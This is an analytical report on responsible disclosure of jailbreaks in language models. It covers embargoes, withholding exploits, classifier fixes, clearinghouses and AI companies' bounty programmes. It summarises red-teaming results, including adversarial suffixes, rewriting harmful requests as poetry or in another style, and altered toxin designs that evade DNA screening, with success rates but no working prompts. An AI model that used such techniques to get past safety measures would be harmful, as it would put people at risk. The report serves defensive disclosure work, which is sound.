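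> Quince 4 gives harmful chemical advice when someone writes the request in style X. I tested it on 3 March through your API, with default settings. It answered 31 of 40 requests in style X, and 1 of the same 40 in plain prose. I've attached 30 of the prompts, with the time of each attempt so you can find the answers in your logs. I'm keeping the other ten to test your fix. A chemist who read the answers thinks nine would help someone make a weapon. Other companies' models have the same weakness, and I'm writing to them today.

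The developers of Medlar and Sloe get the same letter with their own results. Companies whose models she has not tested get a shorter one:

> Models from more than one company give harmful chemical advice when someone writes the request in style X. I've attached 15 prompts in that style so you can check your own models. They ask for things most models refuse but that would do little damage, such as a fake doctor's note. If your model complies, please test it on more dangerous requests, and contact me if you need help.

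This letter names no vulnerable model, so an employee who leaks it does not give away a list of targets. After the two hosted models have been repaired, an organisation that checks applicants' identities gives accredited researchers access to the data, with this note:

> The files contain 30 requests, each in plain prose and in style X, with the scores for three models and the grading rules. I left out ten requests that I still use for testing and removed substances and quantities from the answers. Copies of Sloe 1 remain vulnerable, so please keep the prompts on this server. You may publish totals without asking me.

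The public version comes out at the same time:

> On 3 March, a change of writing style got Quince 4 to answer 31 of 40 requests for harmful chemical advice. Medlar 2 answered 18 and Sloe 1 answered 35. Quince's developer changed its model on 2 April, and Medlar's on 20 April. Both models now refuse all ten test requests I had kept back. Anyone can download Sloe 1, and existing copies will stay vulnerable, so companies that use it should add their own filter. I am not publishing the style, the prompts or the answers.

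The public version is short, but it names the companies, gives the failure rates and lets readers work out how long each fix took. An attacker learns that some change of style worked, which is already well known among people who jailbreak models.

### An attack published in full

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented an automated way to generate text that can be appended to a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. Before publication, they shared their results with the organisations hosting the large closed models they studied. They then disclosed the research in full, and expected the paper's examples to stop working soon.

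They gave several reasons for publishing. The techniques were easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team could eventually have discovered them. Handmade jailbreaks were circulating widely, so publishing would add little harm "for the time being". They also wanted people to understand the danger before AI systems began to take more actions on their own.

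The argument that someone else would have made the same finding is weak by itself, and Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against such reasoning three years earlier. The argument that jailbreaks already existed is stronger, because it concerns what attackers already had. But it held only for 2023, when models were less capable, and anyone relying on it now has to redo the estimate.

Telling the companies first gave them a chance to block the printed examples. It did much less to counter the method, and Zou and colleagues said it was unclear whether anyone could adequately address the underlying problem. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that major developers now regularly test and train their models against this kind of attack, though they might have done so without Zou and colleagues' paper.

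*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a more recent paper on automated attacks, makes a similar case for openness. Its authors intend to release their code and trained models without restrictions so that other researchers can reproduce the attacks. But they will not release the prompts or the models' answers as a separate dataset, because using those takes no technical skill or computing power. Withholding the dataset stops people who can only copy and paste, at least until someone more capable runs the code and posts the results.

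### The poems that nobody printed

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are more likely to answer harmful requests written in verse. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and had a language model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. Across 25 models from nine providers, the handmade poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The automated ones succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same requests in prose.

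The paper gives results for every model and every category of harm. It explains the method in general terms and prints a harmless stand-in, a short poem asking how to bake a layer cake, but includes none of the working poems. The team contacted all the companies before publishing. eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that, according to Bisconti, only Anthropic replied.

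According to The Independent, Bisconti told the Guardian that they had withheld the poems because the method is easy to replicate. Zou and colleagues, however, had given the ease of their method as a reason to publish. Both positions can make sense if one concerns how easy a method is to discover and the other how easy a finished prompt is to use.

The study's own figures give a rough idea of what withholding the poems protected:

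| Model | Success of the 20 handmade poems | Success of the automated poems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 6% |

An attacker targeting DeepSeek's model hardly needed the handmade poems, since software could produce poems that worked most of the time. The handmade poems did far better than the automated ones against the two Claude models, so withholding them may have mattered more there. The comparison is loose, because the two sets made different requests and 20 poems is a small sample. The software also used five of the withheld poems as style examples, so an outsider who knew only the general idea might have done worse.

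The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he called for the team to release its data, though he did not say why. According to a reader's comment under the post, another critic, David Gerard, regards papers of this sort as marketing. Seven of the ten authors list the AI company DEXAI as an affiliation, which gives outsiders a reason to want to see the evidence, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

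The secrecy was also incomplete, because the New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review ran in May 2026 included a line of verse from one of the prompts. Researchers who withhold an exploit from publication also have to keep it from journalists.

### Toxin designs behind a committee

A Microsoft study published in Science in October 2025 tested the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether an order could produce a dangerous protein. Working entirely on computers, the researchers used AI design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of toxins such as ricin, and some of the screening software could not detect them reliably.

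The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for about two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the team worked with DNA synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to create and distribute patches, and delayed publication until the patches were in wide use. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, on average, the updated tools caught 97% of the altered sequences that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original toxins.

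The other 3% are a good reason to keep some data private even after the fix. A complete list of sequences, with each screening tool's results, would show an attacker which promising designs still got through.

Before publishing, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The compromise was tiered access, in which the paper is public but anyone who wants the sensitive data or code has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The tiers are based on hazard and range from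 low-risk summaries to the critical software. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides.

IBBIS is not fully independent of the study. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS staff member among the contributors, and Microsoft paid for an endowment to run the access programme in perpetuity. A committee is still better placed to be impartial than the authors would be if they judged requests themselves, but a scientist who suspects the study is wrong has to apply to an organisation with some stake in it.

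The outside scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes that encode proteins of concern* mostly discussed the danger, and none of them attacked the restrictions. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but pointed out that the study had not considered whether anyone could make the proteins, which takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The withheld sequences may therefore be less useful to an attacker than they seem.

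A permanent archive suits toxin data, which could remain dangerous for decades, but it would be an expensive way to store a jailbreak that stops working after a few months. For language models, tiered access makes most sense for harmful outputs and for exploits that still work on open-weight models. The idea has also spread within biology. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a report from NTI|bio that proposes tiers of access to the AI tools themselves.

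### Two exceptions in Transluce's policy

Under its policy dated 27 August 2026, Transluce will generally disclose new security vulnerabilities to both developers and the public. Two of the policy's exceptions concern the level of detail.

Under its policy on information hazards, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, such as specific details that enable the production of dangerous weapons materials. The policy specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems where nobody could feasibly patch the flaw. Transluce may also give developers more specific information than it gives the public.

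The emphasis on unpatchable systems is sensible, but attackers can strip an open-weight model's safeguards anyway, so the dangerous output usually needs more protection than the exploit. The exception also relies heavily on Transluce's own judgement of what would do more harm than good, and the policy provides no outside review of that judgement.

The other exception protects the integrity of evaluations. Transluce commits to giving specific, representative and reproducible examples, but it may withhold some attack strings (the exact texts that trigger the flaw) to check whether a fix works. Suppose the researcher sends Quince's developer 30 prompts and keeps ten private. After the developer's first attempt to repair its model, none of the 30 work, but five of the ten still do. The developer has probably blocked the examples without fixing the weakness, but the repair would have looked complete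 if the researcher had sent all 40.

For this to be a fair test, she should choose the ten at random before she sends the rest. Otherwise the private prompts may be harder to block than the ones she sends. Ten is also a small sample. Even if all ten fail, she can be 95% confident only that the success rate of similar prompts is below about 26%. To lower that limit to 5%, she would need 59 private prompts, all of which fail.

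The developer of a hosted model can also read whatever a tester types. Once she has run her private prompts, they are in the company's logs, and an engineer could add them to the next round of training. She needs either new prompts for each test or an agreement that the company won't train on hers.

### Objections to holding details back

Withholding details makes a claim harder to check. Readers of the poetry study can still check some of its claims against the published tables. For example, the introduction puts the increase in success rates from verse at up to threefold, while the results table shows a more than sevenfold increase for DeepSeek's models. But readers cannot check whether the poems asked for the same things as the prose, or whether the graders judged the answers correctly. Restricted access to the withheld material can help with those checks.

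Another partial remedy is to publish exploits with mild requests. This works best when each prompt is written around its own request, as in a jailbreak written as a poem. If a universal jailbreak is a fixed text that works with any request, a reader can replace the mild request with a dangerous one.

Secrecy can also protect developers from embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the confidentiality agreements in current reporting programmes serve companies' reputations more than public safety. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. This seems right, because details that can embarrass a company, such as its name, its model's failure rate and the number of weeks it took to respond, are rarely much use to someone writing a jailbreak. However, a company can dispute a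 result when nobody else has seen the evidence, so the researcher may need an outside expert who has seen it and will vouch for it.

The strongest objection to withholding details is that it fails when attackers can easily rediscover them. Bisconti himself told the New York Times that poetry is only one example, and that nearly any change of style can get a request past the safeguards. If so, keeping 20 poems private does little to stop patient attackers, though it may still stop the much larger number of impatient ones. Withholding also hinders defenders less when rediscovery is easy, because they can produce their own examples as readily as attackers can.

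Withholding matters most for exploits that are hard to rediscover, and developers who need those exploits can receive them privately. A finder who holds back too much can fix that by releasing more later, as IBBIS can with the toxin data, but no one can take back an exploit once it is public.

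## Who should be told first, and how long should they have?

A finder should normally tell the developer first, because the developer can change the model. Deciding whom to tell is harder when one technique works on several companies' models, since each company that is told can protect its users but might also leak the technique. The finder also has to decide how long to wait for companies that work at different speeds, and whether to tell a government before they have finished their fixes.

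### When several companies have the same weakness

In the last section's invented example, a change of writing style got harmful chemical advice from three models. If the researcher reported it on 3 March, Quince's developer took 30 days to change its model and Medlar's took 48. If Quince's developer had announced its fix in a blog post about the attack, any reader could have tried the same style on Medlar, which stayed vulnerable for another 18 days.

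The companies therefore need a common publication date, but the faster company doesn't have to delay its repair. It can change a hosted model on day 30 and announce the change on the common date.

It's safest to agree on a publication date before sending the exploit. The researcher's first message can name the model and the type of harm, propose a date, and ask who at the company will handle the report. Once the company agrees to keep the finding private until then, she sends the prompts. If several companies are involved and want different dates, she can start with the earliest and extend it if someone gives a good reason. Shortening an embargo is harder, because people will already have planned around the later date.

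A company that refuses any embargo is a difficult case because it could publish the researcher's prompts at any time, but its users stay exposed if she withholds them. She could send it only mild examples, like those in her letter to companies whose models she had not tested.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose every company has a 2% chance of leaking the finding in any month. Over three months, the risk of a leak is 6% if the researcher tells one company and 26% if they tell five. It's probably still right to tell all five if their models are vulnerable, because a company left out can do nothing until the attack is public. But the researcher has little reason to send the full exploit to a sixth company whose model resisted it.

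The same model may also reach customers through several firms. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension, it restored access through its own products first and promised to restore it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. A finder should ask whether a repair covers every route to the model. Under its disclosure policy, Transluce may share details with the platforms that host a vulnerable model and with other developers whose systems may have the same vulnerability.

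### FLARE-AI and the problem of many forms

Most finders have to do all this themselves. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

The eight out of 12 include systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. A developer that has paid to fix a weakness has no commercial reason to help a rival fix it too.

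Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who found the right forms had to describe the same flaw in different ways. One OpenAI form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has 53. Recipients said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, so they could decide which reports to handle first. A jailbreak that will be presented at a conference within days can't wait in the usual queue. But only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about publication.

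Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and four at coordination bodies. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence may be a crime.

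When the finder names the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, which may include developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. She chooses among them, and the software sends each one the same machine-readable report. She can also download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

This saves the finder a lot of typing, but companies that receive the same report still have to agree on when to make it public. FLARE-AI leaves the finder or a coordinator to arrange that date. The finder also needs to choose recipients carefully, because some incident databases exist to inform the public and shouldn't receive a working jailbreak during an embargo.

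Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so it may suit finders elsewhere less well. The form also doesn't format reports for any particular regulator or replace a company's legal duties. For example, a company that must report an incident under the European Union's AI Act would need to do so separately.

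### When a government hears early

An incident in June 2026 shows what can happen when officials learn of a jailbreak before anyone has agreed on how serious it is. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials two days later to share a report on how it had jailbroken the model. The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended the model for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

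The two sides described the finding very differently. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached capabilities that threatened national security. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one, and that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder interpretation, but there was no agreed severity scale that could have settled the question before the government acted.

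Anthropic does not say whether Amazon contacted it first. Amazon is a major investor in the company and sells access to its models, so it presumably knew whom to contact. If Anthropic heard only through the government, it lost the chance to check the report before the order. If Amazon told both at about the same time, the government might have acted just as quickly.

A government can order a model offline but can't retrain the model's safeguards. If it does so over a reported flaw that turns out to be minor, millions of people may lose a useful product. But a government can also be the only body able to make a negligent developer act, and it may know about attacks that the developer can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to notify governments even when a confidentiality agreement covers their work.

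For a serious finding, a sensible default would be to tell the developer first and the government a few days later, once the developer has had time to reproduce the result and reply. The finder should tell both at the same time if attackers are already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, or if the developer has a record of ignoring reports. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks. This should make early notice more common, although the company will often decide which ones count as significant.

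### How long the embargo should last

The embargoes described so far vary widely. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 waited 90 days, while Microsoft's team kept its toxin study confidential for about two years. For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce generally limits the embargo to 60 days after it notifies the developer. It extends the embargo only by mutual agreement and only while the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability.

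The limit applies only to security vulnerabilities, which Transluce defines narrowly. A finding counts as one only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify, but one with no feasible fix would not, and Transluce would presumably have to decide case by case how to handle it.

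That makes some sense, because a deadline doesn't help if a flaw can't be fixed. But it also gives developers a reason to say that a flaw can't be fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The two disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

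Both positions can be partly right, because blocking one technique is much easier than making a model resist jailbreaks in general. An embargo should therefore depend on the particular technique, since nothing would ever be published if researchers had to wait for a general solution.

For behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, Transluce sets no fixed period and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers the effect of publicity, whether a specific fix exists, and whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period. If a chatbot gives bad advice to people in a mental health crisis, their families can act on a warning immediately, and delaying publication by sixty days would mostly protect the company's reputation.

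Under two exceptions in the policy, Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects Transluce from legal threats during an embargo and gives developers a reason to treat researchers better. But the people who use a hostile company's chatbot aren't to blame for the company's conduct, so in these cases Transluce should be especially careful about publishing anything an attacker could use immediately.

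The other exception covers evaluations where a developer gives Transluce privileged access. The contract may include confidentiality terms that prevent Transluce from following its usual rules, though Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of those rules. As a result, the 60-day limit may not apply to some of the most thorough tests.

Transluce wrote its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, the requirement obliges evaluators to publish and implement a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities found during those evaluations. On that description, one evaluator could allow 30 days and another 120, and both would comply. The requirement is still useful because developers know the terms in advance and outsiders can check whether an evaluator has kept to them.

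### When the fix is a retrained classifier

A developer often responds to a jailbreak by retraining the classifier that screens conversations. Engineers reproduce the jailbreak, collect or generate variations of it, and train the classifier to recognise them. They then check how many it still misses and how many harmless requests it now blocks. The second check can take much of the time, because a classifier can stop jailbreaks by blocking too much.

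Anthropic took at most 18 days to repair Fable 5, from the government's order on 12 June to the company's announcement on 30 June. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, so users usually still get some answer.

Conditions in this case were unusually favourable for a fast fix because the company's newest models were offline, the government was involved, and Amazon helped to review the evidence. A developer handling a routine report, one among many, will probably take longer. The suspension also meant that nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 while engineers worked on the fix. An embargo normally runs while the model is still in use, so a slow fix leaves people exposed.

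Developers usually have to choose between using a rough fix early and waiting for a more accurate one. Suppose a model receives five million legitimate coding requests a day. After three days of work, the company has a classifier that stops the jailbreak but wrongly blocks 0.2% of those requests, or 10,000 a day. Two more weeks of work would reduce that to 0.02%, or 1,000 a day. Using the rough version during those two weeks would block 140,000 legitimate requests.

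If only the finder seems to know about the jailbreak, the company might reasonably spend the two weeks improving the classifier before switching it on. But if criminals are already using the jailbreak to attack hospitals, the company should switch on the rough version today and apologise to its customers. Anthropic says it would immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks.

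The finder can agree on two dates with the developer, one for a temporary block and one for the finished classifier. If the developer misses the first date, she learns early that it may not be taking the report seriously. If it meets the first date, she can more readily extend the second, since users already have some protection.

An extension can be justified if the developer's test results show that the new classifier still blocks too much legitimate work, or if another affected company is a week from finishing its fix. It can also be justified if the prompts that the finder held back still work, which means the fix is incomplete. A short wait after the fix can also be useful, because attackers may find a variation that the classifier misses. For a hosted model, a wait of two weeks might be enough.

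Evidence that someone else has the jailbreak should shorten the embargo. A draft severity scale from Anthropic gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the highest to one that is public. The same jailbreak can therefore become more urgent once someone posts it on a forum. Keeping it secret then does much less to stop attackers, while customers who haven't seen the post still don't know they are at risk. The finder should tell every recipient immediately and publish at least a warning, even if the finished classifier is weeks away.

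Anthropic's draft also allows a higher severity rating when a jailbreak has no near-term fix. The lack of a fix might lead a finder to keep quiet for longer, since the exploit will remain useful to attackers. It is also a reason to warn customers sooner, because they may need to stop using the model for certain tasks. The finder can announce the weakness on schedule and withhold the exploit until a fix exists, or permanently if one never does.

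### Who could coordinate all this?

Developers can already warn each other through an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a finder who tells one member can't assume the others will hear about it. Even if they do, she would still have to contact companies outside the agreement herself.

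The US government has set up a clearinghouse for a related problem, software vulnerabilities. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that it had been named GOLD EAGLE and had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

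The order mentions software vulnerabilities but not jailbreaks. If someone jailbreaks an AI model and uses it to find a bug in a hospital's server software, the bug is a clear case for the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, but it's much less clear that the clearinghouse would handle the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, as a separate step, to notify officials about significant jailbreaks.

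Some of the same people may still handle both problems. According to the law firm K&L Gates' briefing *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), GOLD EAGLE sends selected reports to VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that also receives reports from FLARE-AI. CERT/CC's staff know how to get several vendors to agree on a date, but they would need outside specialists to judge a model's chemistry advice.

Companies had reasons to hesitate about joining GOLD EAGLE. K&L Gates found that by 29 July, two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how to take part or how it would keep submissions confidential. The main law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026. It was also unclear whether a report sent through a university-run platform would count as shared with the government, which the legal protection may require.

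CERT/CC's parent institute must avoid conflicts of interest, which should reassure companies that worry about competitors seeing their data. But it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War. The executive order gives a consulting role to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A developer outside the United States might reasonably prefer a coordinator with fewer ties to one government.

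Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in AI models. It would verify the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, accept reports year-round, and grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long developers take to fix each model.

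A clearinghouse would solve several of the problems above. The finder would deal with one organisation, and a company couldn't keep her report from its competitors. Officials would receive an independent assessment along with the alarming news. Neither side had such an assessment in the Fable 5 case. Because everyone would be notified at once, a government could still act before the developer has replied, so the clearinghouse would need to grade reports quickly and carefully.

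The clearinghouse would also depend on the companies it is supposed to hold to account, because they would pay the bounties and could refuse to join. A developer that disliked its published repair times might leave. Setting companies' contributions several years ahead would help, as would a rule that the clearinghouse keeps reporting on companies that withdraw.

The greatest danger of a clearinghouse is theft. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers who want to exploit them before anyone fixes them. A thief who broke in could get working jailbreaks for every developer's models instead of just one company's, and an employee could sell them.

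How much a thief could take depends on how long the clearinghouse keeps its exploits. If it received 20 jailbreaks a month, it would hold about 40 at a time if it deleted each one after a 60-day embargo, but 1,200 after five years if it kept them all. Many of the older ones would no longer work on hosted models, but some might still work on open-weight models or on products whose developers never fixed them.

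FLARE-AI avoids a central store by not keeping reports, but some risk of theft remains. A report sent to five companies leaves a copy with each, and the one with the weakest security may be the easiest to steal from. An organisation that keeps no reports also can't test whether an old jailbreak works on a new model, or host the shared datasets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to train classifiers on.

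A clearinghouse could store its records separately from the exploits. It can keep dates, severity grades and companies' responses permanently, because a thief can do little with them once the embargo is over. Finders could encrypt the exploits they send to developers through the clearinghouse, so that its staff open only those they have to grade. The clearinghouse could keep a small sample of the exploits on offline computers for later testing and delete the rest.

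## What do AI companies' reporting programmes accept, and on what terms?

Nobody has yet built the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, so a finder has to use whatever channel each company offers. Some companies offer none, and many others accept reports of ordinary software bugs but exclude jailbreaks or don't mention them.

### A survey of 264 companies

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods compared the reporting policies of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They took the names from product lists kept by Gartner, a technology research firm. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard place for a website's security contact), searched the bug bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. They also used archived pages to trace how policies changed, and compared the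 policies with 320 public AI incidents and 260 academic papers.

At 96 companies, or 36%, they found no public way to report a vulnerability of any kind. These companies lacked a channel even for ordinary security flaws, so the figure is not the share that refuse jailbreak reports. A researcher who found one of them leaking its customers' passwords would have had no public address to write to. The team may have missed a few contacts, and two of the companies may have closed down. The overall figure is also a poor guide to the developers of the best-known models, since only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

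About 40% of the 264 companies pay for reports, and another 16% have a formal policy but don't pay. Most other companies with a reporting channel give only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mention AI vulnerabilities, but those that don't may still act on them. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI, but the company has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code.

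Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly accept or exclude each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

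The numbers are small because few policies go into this much detail, but companies are clearly more willing to accept reports of familiar security harms. For example, the company that made the garden shop's chatbot will want to know if it reveals another customer's address, whatever trick caused the leak, but will probably call it expected behaviour if someone gets the chatbot to write an insulting limerick.

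The most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Some companies also said that they couldn't reliably reproduce such problems or directly fix them. Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason is fair for the limerick but not for chemical weapons, which endanger people outside the session. The second is weak because Google pays people to report software bugs, which nobody can fully prevent either.

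Companies that pay for AI vulnerabilities mostly use their existing reward scales. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 did not distinguish between these and other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI vulnerability was higher than its top reward for a traditional one.

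Most of these rules are recent. The earliest change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The next was at Asana, a project-management software company, which began accepting reports of prompt injection. The paper dates this to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates look too early, since Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI only in May 2022. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Of the companies that made changes in 2025, seven were addressing AI for the first time.

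The policies match the academic papers better than they match the incidents. Security researchers and companies both concentrate on technical attacks, but discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the incidents, and only 5% of companies accept reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on the press, which is more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a vulnerability that a company quietly fixed. A bounty may also be the wrong tool for misinformation, since there may be no specific fault to fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track such problems through separate safety reports and usage monitoring, but don't argue for including them in bounties.

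### Where could a jailbreak go?

The survey ends in August 2025, and some of the largest developers have changed their programmes since then. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example finds that her change of writing style also gets harmful chemical advice from Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's models. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.)

Anthropic's highest-paying programme might not accept the researcher's report. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. The jailbreak must produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, which Anthropic shows only to accepted participants. Anyone can apply at any time, and participants get free access to the latest model with its classifiers switched on. Anthropic grades the answers at its sole discretion, using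 an internal rubric. The researcher has found a way to get chemical advice, so she would first have to show that it also works for biology.

She could instead email the jailbreak to Anthropic. The May 2026 rules of the company's separate bounty for bugs in its infrastructure and code exclude jailbreaks but give an address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind, but they are right that an address falls far short of a programme with clear terms.

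If her jailbreak had helped with hacking, she could have used a better channel, which Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 after the model's suspension. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

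OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is closer to Anthropic's biology programme. OpenAI chooses the participants and grades their reports against a rubric they haven't seen. Its confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an OpenAI bounty for safety vulnerabilities for requiring that they be reproducible at least half the time. The post reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. It says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust.

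The criticism of the 50% rule is stronger. A jailbreak that works one time in five wouldn't qualify, even though an attacker can repeat it until it works. The rule makes reports quicker to check, but OpenAI could get much of that benefit by asking for the time of each attempt and looking up the model's answers in its logs.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The two also tried the in-product reporting tools that Google relies on instead. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on these reports. Neither tool lets a finder describe how a jailbreak works, which is the information an engineer needs most.

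Yet Piao and colleagues rank Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively support AI vulnerability reports, because both explain in some detail which other AI vulnerabilities they accept. So a company can have one of the best AI policies in the survey and still lack a proper channel for reporting a jailbreak that produces weapons advice.

SpaceXAI's bounty excludes problems with its models and tells people to report them to an email address instead. When Barton-Cooper sent his universal jailbreak there, he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may ignore such reports because they fear lawsuits, in which a record of known risks could help prove negligence. That is possible, but having too few staff to read the reports would have the same result. A court might also think worse of a company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons than of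 one that acted on it.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Payment | May the finder publish? | May she tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | No clear right |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
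| Anthropic's email address | Any | None promised | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A bounty | Only with consent | No clear right |
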